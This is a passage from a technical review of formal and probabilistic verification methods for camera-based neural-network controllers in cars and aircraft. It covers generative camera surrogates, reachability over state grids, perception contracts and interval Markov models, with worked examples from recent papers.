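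This method suits semantic segmentation because the enlarged set covers all the pixels together. Separate guarantees of 99.9% for 1,000 pixels could leave no guarantee for the whole image, since the risks of error may add up to 100%. But the verifier ran out of memory when many pixels could change, so Hashemi and colleagues replaced the trained substitute with a block that clips the large network's own output to a region built from sampled outputs.

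Tumlin and colleagues included the version with a trained substitute in NNV3 and tested it on TinyYOLO, an object detector, under noise of 1/255. Each of three properties took 111 to 132 seconds to establish. The guarantee is that, with 99.9% confidence in the calibration, at least 99.9% of random inputs give an output inside the set. This required 9,230 calibration inputs, just enough if the second-largest difference sets the margin. They stress that the result is not an over-approximation, since the set may omit some outputs.

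For a single property, counting violations on random inputs gives the same guarantee with fewer samples. If 6,905 random inputs cause no violation, the violation rate is below 0.1% at 99.9% confidence. The calibrated set is more useful for checking many properties, because engineers can test each one against the same set. If a weather generator feeds the network, the random inputs would be latent codes, and the result would again depend on how often the generator produces each condition.

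Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025), in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, have the verifier run random inputs through the network and record each neuron's range, which is usually much narrower than the range a sound verifier would compute. A result of Wilks limits how often new inputs can fall outside a sampled range. For example, if 4,603 random inputs give a neuron's highest value, then with 99% confidence at most 0.1% of further inputs exceed it. The paper also uses extreme-value theory to bound how far they exceed it. With at least 99% confidence, the method certified noise radii up to 3.31 times as large as those of *PROVEN* and up to 2.26 times as large as those of randomized smoothing, two earlier probabilistic methods.

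### Safety in one particular storm

A low average failure rate, like a generator's average error, can hide extreme cases, including a storm in which the network fails completely. The average may satisfy an insurer or the operator of a large fleet, whose losses also average out, but it is little help to someone driving into a particular storm. The risk of a single journey also depends on whether errors occur in runs, so estimating it requires a model of how errors follow one another, such as the interval Markov models used for vehicles.

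The bounds of Kumar and Weber apply to a single storm only if the distribution of its images is close enough to the original one, and it is usually too far away. Suppose the network's overall error rate is 5% and similar storms make up 10% of the test images. All the errors could have occurred in those storms, so the error rate in them could be as high as 50%. If such storms make up 5% or less of the images, their error rate could be 100%. The Hellinger bound cannot be lower than this, since it depends only on the overall error rate and the distance between the distributions.

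Conformal prediction can give a probabilistic bound on the error rate in a new storm if each storm, rather than each image, counts as one item of calibration data. Suppose engineers measure the network's error rate in 19 storms, using the same number of images from each. If a new storm is exchangeable with those 19, there is at least a 95% chance that its measured error rate will be no higher than the highest of the 19. This bound requires neither a weather model nor a measure of distance between images. It is useful only if the highest of the 19 rates is acceptable, and because it applies to the storm as a whole, the network can still make errors on individual signs.

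The 95% figure also applies only to a storm about which nothing else is known. If the forecast predicts wet snow and all 19 earlier storms were dry, tonight's storm is no longer exchangeable with them. Someone who needs every sign read correctly tonight would need a proof for each image that covers a set of variations that includes tonight's snow.

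## Vehicles and aircraft verified through a learned camera model

A single misread image need not cause an accident. An automated car that misjudges its distance from an obstacle takes another picture a fraction of a second later and can correct its braking. It may also repeat the mistake in every frame until it crashes. Its safety depends on a loop. The state records the physical situation, such as the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle. The camera turns the state into an image, the controller turns the image into a command, and the dynamics, the equations of motion, give the next state:

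s_next = f(s, C(P(s, e))).

Here s is the state, P the camera, C the controller and f the dynamics. The environment e is everything else that affects the image, including weather and light. The specification concerns whole journeys, for example that the car, starting from any state in a given set, stops before it reaches the obstacle.

Engineers know f and C, but P has no formula, so researchers replace it with a perception surrogate, a generative model trained to generate the image the camera would capture in each state. The surrogate takes the state and usually a short latent code as input, whereas a variation model G(x, z) starts from a photograph. Together, the surrogate and the controller therefore form a network with only a few inputs.

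### How small errors grow

A verifier has to account for every path the vehicle could take. The usual method divides the vehicle's possible states into a grid of cells. For each cell, the verifier bounds the commands that the controller could give, computes the region the vehicle could reach next, and marks every cell that overlaps this region. It then repeats these steps from the marked cells.

Bounding the commands separately breaks their link to the state. In a cell that straddles a runway's centreline, aircraft on either side steer back towards it, but the separate bounds also allow an aircraft on the left to steer further left. Rounding the result up to whole cells adds more states that the vehicle can't reach, and the next step starts from all of them.

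In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) show how much a verifier that marks whole cells can overestimate a car's movement. Their car brakes for a stationary vehicle, and each cell covers 0.6 m of distance and 0.3 m/s of speed. In the cell farthest from the obstacle, the car is between 59.4 and 60 m away and moves slower than 0.3 m/s, so it travels at most 1.5 cm in one step of 0.05 seconds. It can still cross into the next cell, and the verifier then has to mark that whole cell, including the edge nearest the obstacle. From that edge, the following step can reach the cell after that. Within 99 steps, or about five seconds, the marked cells extend to the obstacle, although a car this slow would cover at most 1.5 m in that time. With this method, Cai and colleagues could not prove any of their 10,000 cells safe.

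They reduce the error by joining two or three steps of the loop into one large network and rounding to cells only at the end. Analysing two steps together is enough to prove that the slow, distant car is safe. But each extra step adds another copy of the generator and the controller, and analysing more than three together was impractical.

### A generated runway

Earlier researchers had developed the cell-by-cell method for controllers that receive the state directly. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, preprint 2021, journal article 2022) extends it to controllers that receive images. Its example is an aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 m/s with a camera on its wing. The state consists of p, the distance from the centreline in metres, and θ, the heading error. A neural network estimates both from the image, and the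 steering angle is −0.74p − 0.44θ.

The researchers collected 10,000 images from a 200-metre stretch of runway in the flight simulator X-Plane 11 and shrank them to 8 by 16 grey pixels. They then trained a GAN to generate such an image from p, θ and a latent code of two numbers between −1 and 1. The code represents what the state leaves out, mainly the aircraft's position along the runway, which determines whether a dash of the centreline is in view. Most verifiers of the time could not handle the GAN's convolutional layers, so the researchers trained a plain ReLU network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to imitate it. Because images near the edge of the latent range often contained artefacts, the proof lets each number vary only between −0.8 and 0.8, which excludes 36% of the codes.

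The verifier analysed the joined generator and controller and found the smallest and largest steering angle for each of 16,384 cells. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a reasonably small heading error, it provably stays within 10 m of the centreline. If it starts with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, the set of reachable states shrinks within 16 seconds to a small region around the centre and stays there.

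Katz and colleagues then checked the generator against the simulator. For each training image, they searched for the latent code that produced the closest generated image. The distances were mostly small, and the worst match showed the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle. The check also revealed that another generator, which was rejected, drew only the gaps between the centreline's dashes. But the check used the images that the GAN had learned from, so it does not test whether the generator can reproduce new ones, and the proof adds no noise margin to cover the differences between simulator and generated images. Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work.

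### The emergency-braking benchmark

On the taxiing problem, joining two steps at a time shrank the final region around the centreline from 661 cells to 240. Emergency braking, which uses images of 32 by 32 pixels, was harder to verify. The controller acts 20 times a second, so the car barely moves between steps and rounding to cells causes more error. Simulation found crashes from 3,463 of the 10,000 cells. Cai and colleagues proved 384 cells safe by joining two steps and 2,669 by joining three, which left 3,868 undecided.

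Slower controllers were easier to verify, with 7.4% of cells left undecided at 10 commands per second and 3.5% at 5 commands per second. But they were slightly worse at braking, and simulation found crashes from 1.7% and 4.4% more cells, respectively. Judging the controllers by the number of cells proved safe would have favored the one running at 5 commands per second, which braked worst.

The surrogate also allows almost no variation in the images. Its latent code has four numbers, which were drawn from a standard normal distribution during training, but the proof lets each vary only between −0.01 and 0.01. About four in a billion codes drawn from that distribution have all four numbers in this range. The certificates therefore cover many distances and speeds but very little variation in weather, and because the four numbers have no physical meaning, nobody can tell which weather conditions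 are covered.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, conclude that latent codes do more harm than good in verification and remove them. Their surrogate generates exactly one image for each state. During training, they blank out small patches of each real image, measure how much the controller's command changes, and give more weight to errors in the patches that change it most. They also penalize the surrogate when its image leads to a different command from the real one.

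In tests on simulated braking and three simple control games, this gave bounds on the safety margin that were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than those from a GAN with latent codes. When the proof for a cell fails, Geng and colleagues also split the cell along the part of the state that most changes the controller's commands, because a wide range of images causes most of the remaining looseness. In a game of balancing a pole on a cart, this way of splitting reduced the share of starting states left undecided from 21.88% to 8.18%.

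The University of Florida's *New preprint* reports that guarantees for its surrogates transferred to the "real image-based system", but in these benchmarks the "real" images also come from a simulator or game. A surrogate that produces only one image per state also cannot represent differences in weather. If its training images showed the same street in sun and in fog, the squared error would be lowest for their average, a half-foggy street that may match neither. A proof about that averaged image would not cover the street in sun or in fog.

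### Latent codes with a physical meaning

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) keeps the latent code but makes each entry a physical quantity, so a range of codes describes a range of conditions. In its colour version of the braking benchmark, the code is a single number, the altitude of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. An operator can calculate the sun's altitude from the time and place, and so check whether a given journey falls within the certificate's limits.

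The training images came from the driving simulator CARLA, which records the sun's altitude for every frame. The researchers drove 240 simulated approaches, keeping the sun at a fixed altitude during each one, and collected 13,056 frames. The network learned to reproduce each frame from the state and the sun's altitude. Training took about 30 seconds.

The network first turns the state into a coarse grid of numbers, then doubles its resolution three times to reach 32 by 32 pixels. The sun's altitude z enters only near the end, through an operation called feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM:

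h′ = (1 + γ(z))·h + β(z).

Each h is a value in one channel, a layer of the grid. γ and β are linear functions of z, plus a constant, and are the same across the channel. With γ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, a value of 0.5 becomes 1.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.7. The network applies FiLM to the last grid and again to the image, before a final tanh function limits the pixel values. Both γ and β start at zero, so the model ignores the sun at first and learns to add lighting during training. The aim is for the state to control the scene's layout and z to control its appearance.

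Standard verifiers can bound everything in this network except the product of γ(z) and h, for which Akinwande and colleagues use McCormick's inequalities. If γ lies between 0 and 0.4 and h between 0 and 1, their product w satisfies

w ≤ γ, w ≤ 0.4h, w ≥ 0 and w ≥ γ + 0.4h − 0.4.

At γ = 0.2 and h = 0.5 the product is 0.1, and the inequalities place it between 0 and 0.2. Splitting the range of sun altitudes narrows the range of γ, which tightens the bound.

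The design that makes the model easy to verify also limits the lighting it can represent. For a fixed state, the two FiLM operations turn each pixel into tanh(a + bz + cz²), where a, b and c depend on the state. As the sun rises, a pixel can therefore switch between brightening and darkening at most once. The model can't represent a patch of road that brightens, darkens when the shadow of a lamp post crosses it, and then brightens again, because that takes two switches.

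### How closely the world models match

Akinwande and colleagues compared their models with the earlier GANs on frames that were not in their own models' training data. The error is the root-mean-square difference per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Structural similarity compares local patterns of light and dark and is 1 for identical images.

| Benchmark | Camera model | Parameters | Error | Structural similarity |
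|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | GAN | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.191 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

The comparison in the braking rows probably favours the world models. They were trained on the same set of simulated drives that supplied the test frames, and the colour model received the sun's altitude for each frame, while the GANs' codes stayed at the centre of their range. The GANs' training images are unpublished and may have shown different scenes.

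Even the best colour model has a large error by the standards of a certificate. Its error of 0.118 is about 30 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. Over the 3,072 colour values of a frame, this gives a Euclidean distance of about 6.5, compared with roughly 3.9 for Wong and Kolter's model of CIFAR-10 corruptions. The proofs include no margin for this error.

### Deciding every cell

The verification procedure for the braking car tries quick methods before slow ones.

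1. It simulates about 5,000 random starting points and latent codes in each cell. If any of them ends in a crash, which a more precise calculation then confirms, the whole cell counts as unsafe.
2. For the remaining cells, it bounds the reachable states step by step. A cell is safe if the upper bound on the speed falls to zero while the lower bound on the distance is still positive.
3. If the bounds are too loose, it adjusts the straight lines around each ReLU and splits the cell into as many as 36 parts, or 144 for three cells of the grey benchmark.
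4. It joins several steps into one network, as Cai and colleagues did.
5. It works backwards from the crash states to find every state that could lead to them. If the forward bounds at some intermediate step contain none of these states, the cell is safe.

The table gives the results for the 10,000 cells.

| Camera model | Method | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey GAN | Three joined steps | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
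| Grey GAN | New procedure | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Colour world model | New procedure | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The new procedure decided every cell of the grey benchmark. Working backwards decided 3,774 of the safe cells. Joining steps decided only three, and Akinwande and colleagues do not yet know why it helped so little. The calculation took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor, nearly all of it on the cells that had remained undecided.

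This complete result uses Cai and colleagues' GAN, with its tiny box of meaningless codes, so it shows progress in verification but provides almost no evidence about lighting. Only the colour result covers a range of conditions. In that experiment, the procedure decided 81.75% of the cells in 550 hours and had not yet reached 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells. Akinwande and colleagues estimate that finishing would take about 3,600 hours in total.

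No controller could have prevented most of the crashes. At full braking the car slows by 7.9 m/s every second, so it needs 57 m to stop from 30 m/s. By the same calculation, a collision is unavoidable from about 32% of the states on the grid, and the procedure found crashes from about 35% of the cells.

For the colour benchmark, the researchers also replaced the network that estimates distance, because the original uses attention, which is hard to bound. In a trial limited to 10 hours per network, the procedure proved 120 cells safe with a convolutional network, 55 with an attention network of similar size and 10 with an attention network as large as the original. The large attention network was the hardest to verify but also the most accurate, with an average error of 0.17 m compared with 0.38 m for the other two.

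Akinwande and colleagues state that their guarantees hold for the surrogate system, that all its training and test images came from simulators, and that no formal result connects it to a real camera. They also do not claim that the proofs are sound against rounding errors in the software that computes the bounds. The colour model does not include rain or fog, although the same design could take fog density as another input. CARLA can supply images labelled with such settings, but someone photographing real streets would have to measure the conditions for each frame.

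### Bounding the error instead of drawing the image

A perception contract gives, for each true state, a set of estimates that the vision system may return. The proof replaces the camera and the vision system with this set, so it doesn't require generating images, and shows that the vehicle stays safe whichever of these estimates it receives. Because the proof doesn't analyze the vision system directly, that system can be far too large for any neural network verifier.

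Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, obtain the set from data. They sample states and environments, run the vision system on each, and fit a function that predicts its typical estimate in each state. They then fit a radius around this prediction, which also depends on the state, so that a chosen share of the samples falls inside. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the share in the sample can exceed the true share:

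true share ≥ sample share − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), with probability at least 1 − δ.

About 34,500 samples are needed to keep the gap between the share of samples within the radius and the true share below one percentage point with 99.9% confidence. With that many samples, the radius would have to include every one of them to guarantee a true share of at least 99%.

Strictly, the inequality applies only to a contract chosen before the samples are drawn, but the algorithm fits the contract to those same samples. Testing the contract on fresh samples would give a valid figure. Even when a high share of estimates obey the contract, the safety proof covers a journey only if every estimate on it does. If 99% of estimates obey the contract and failures are independent, the proof covers only 37% of journeys with 100 frames.

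Li and colleagues applied the method to a simulated aircraft landing from 2,300 m out and to a drone flying through gates. If the contract for a range of environments is too loose for a proof, their algorithm narrows the range and fits a new contract, repeating this until it finds a proof or a counterexample. The algorithm identified lighting conditions under which the landing system meets its safety requirement, and found that the system may violate the requirement when the sun is low.

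*Assuring Safety of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control* (2022) describes contracts that bound the error when drones use cameras to estimate their positions relative to one another. In experiments with five levels of fog in the simulator AirSim, the bound grew much faster with the distance between drones when the fog was thicker. A controller that is provably safe under the clear-weather contract may therefore have no safety proof in thick fog, even if the vision system usually still works.

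Contracts were still in use in September 2026. The controller in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a contract in reverse to infer, from the latest state estimate, every state the vehicle could be in, and then acts on the riskiest one. Whether the vision system satisfies the contract still has to be tested empirically because, according to the paper, the system depends on the environment in complex ways.

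For a flat object of known shape, geometry can provide the bound instead. In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) calculate how a stop sign or runway marking appears from each camera position, with no training images. They use this calculation to build a network that estimates the camera's position with a guaranteed maximum error. The guarantee holds only if the real image, reduced to black and white, differs from the calculated one by no more than a set amount of pixel noise. Snow stuck to the sign would count toward that limit, and its effect can't be calculated from the geometry.

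### Safety as a probability

Some vision systems fail too often for any worst-case proof of safety, because a detector that sometimes misses an obstacle misses it in every frame in the worst case. An interval Markov model gives a probability of safety instead. It divides the states into bins and, for each bin, gives a range for the probability of each possible output of the vision system. A program called a model checker then computes the lowest probability of a safe journey that these ranges allow.

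Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, build the ranges for a braking car that uses the object detector YOLO11. Suppose there are 20 bins and the detector finds the obstacle in 800 of 1,000 frames taken from one of them. For 95% confidence that the ranges for all the bins hold together, the range for this bin is about 0.76 to 0.84. This range is for the bin's average, and detection is usually better at the near end of the bin than at the far end. If a smooth curve fitted to all the data changes by 0.06 across the bin, Cleaveland and colleagues widen the range by 0.06 on each side, giving 0.70 to 0.90. They assume in the proof that this is enough and leave theoretical study of the assumption to future work.

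They recorded 181,000 detector outputs in CARLA, both hits and misses, and then ran the braking system 500 times from 50 m away at 20 m/s. It crashed 330 times, which puts the true crash rate between 62% and 70%. The range from the interval model contained the true rate for every bin width they tried. A simpler method, which used the observed detection rates without confidence intervals, never did. But the frames came from only 500 drives, so intervals that treat them as independent may be too narrow.

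### Does the model still fit?

All these models describe the environment their data came from. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) adds a separate probability that an interval model still fits a new environment.

Suppose that each estimate of vehicle position in one bin is either accurate or inaccurate. In the original environment, 180 of 200 estimates are accurate, so the 95% interval for the accuracy rate is 0.850 to 0.938. From such intervals, the model checker might calculate that a journey is safe with a probability of at least 69%. In the new environment, 45 of 50 estimates are accurate. If every rate was equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives a 70% probability that the new rate lies inside the old interval.

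If this bin were the whole model, the nested guarantee would be a 70% probability that the chance of a safe journey in the new environment is at least 69%. Multiplying the two figures gives an overall chance of at least 48%. Reporting them separately is more informative, because more data from the new environment can change only the 70%.

If only 30 of the 50 new estimates were accurate, the probability of a fit would be practically zero. But it would also be only about 4% if all 50 were accurate, because the new rate would then probably be above 0.938. A low probability means the environment has changed, but not necessarily that it has become more dangerous.

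A real model has hundreds of bins, and the guarantee requires the new rates to lie inside their intervals in every bin. If two independent bins each have a 70% probability of fitting, the probability that both fit is 49%. Peper and colleagues report the median probability over the bins rather than the lowest, because the lowest depends heavily on bins with little data. The median is useful for detecting a change, but it can be far higher than the probability that the whole model fits.

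Their first case study is a simulated agent that moves towards a target whose position it can only estimate with noise. With 576 bins and 200 estimates in each, the guaranteed chance of success was 69% from the farthest starting point and 84% from the nearest one they report. In a separate comparison, halving the width of the bins raised the guaranteed chance from 3.6% to 99.98%.

Peper and colleagues then shifted the agent's estimates by a constant amount to imitate a changed environment. The median probability that the model fit was between 65% and 78% in four tests without a shift, and zero in all ten tests with shifts of 2.45 units or more. The model was right to be rejected at these shifts, because it guaranteed a success rate of at least 58%, while the true rate fell to 50.5% at the smallest shift and 2.5% at the largest. The researchers left out smaller shifts because they could not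 establish whether the model still applied, so the experiment does not show how the method handles a slight change, such as thin haze.

The other case study is a standard control problem in which a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. A neural network estimates the car's position from noisy images. The model has 1,008 bins with 100 images each, and it guarantees a 99.91% chance of reaching the top within 200 steps from two starting states. In both, the car is already close to the top and moving towards it at nearly full speed, so it needs only a few steps. Validation on 50 new runs in the same conditions showed that wider intervals are more likely to fit new data but lower the guaranteed chance of success.

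Weather is a problem for both kinds of interval model because they treat the vision system's errors as independent random draws at every step. Suppose a detector misses every obstacle on the one day in ten that is foggy and works perfectly on the others, so that it finds the obstacle in 90% of all frames. A model with independent frames puts the chance of missing ten in a row at one in 10 billion, but the true chance is one in ten. A worst-case proof does not have this problem. Akinwande and colleagues let the sun's altitude change arbitrarily from one frame to the next, which includes the case where it stays the same. The remedy for an interval model is to fit a separate model to each level of fog and keep the level fixed for the whole journey, which requires enough data from every level.
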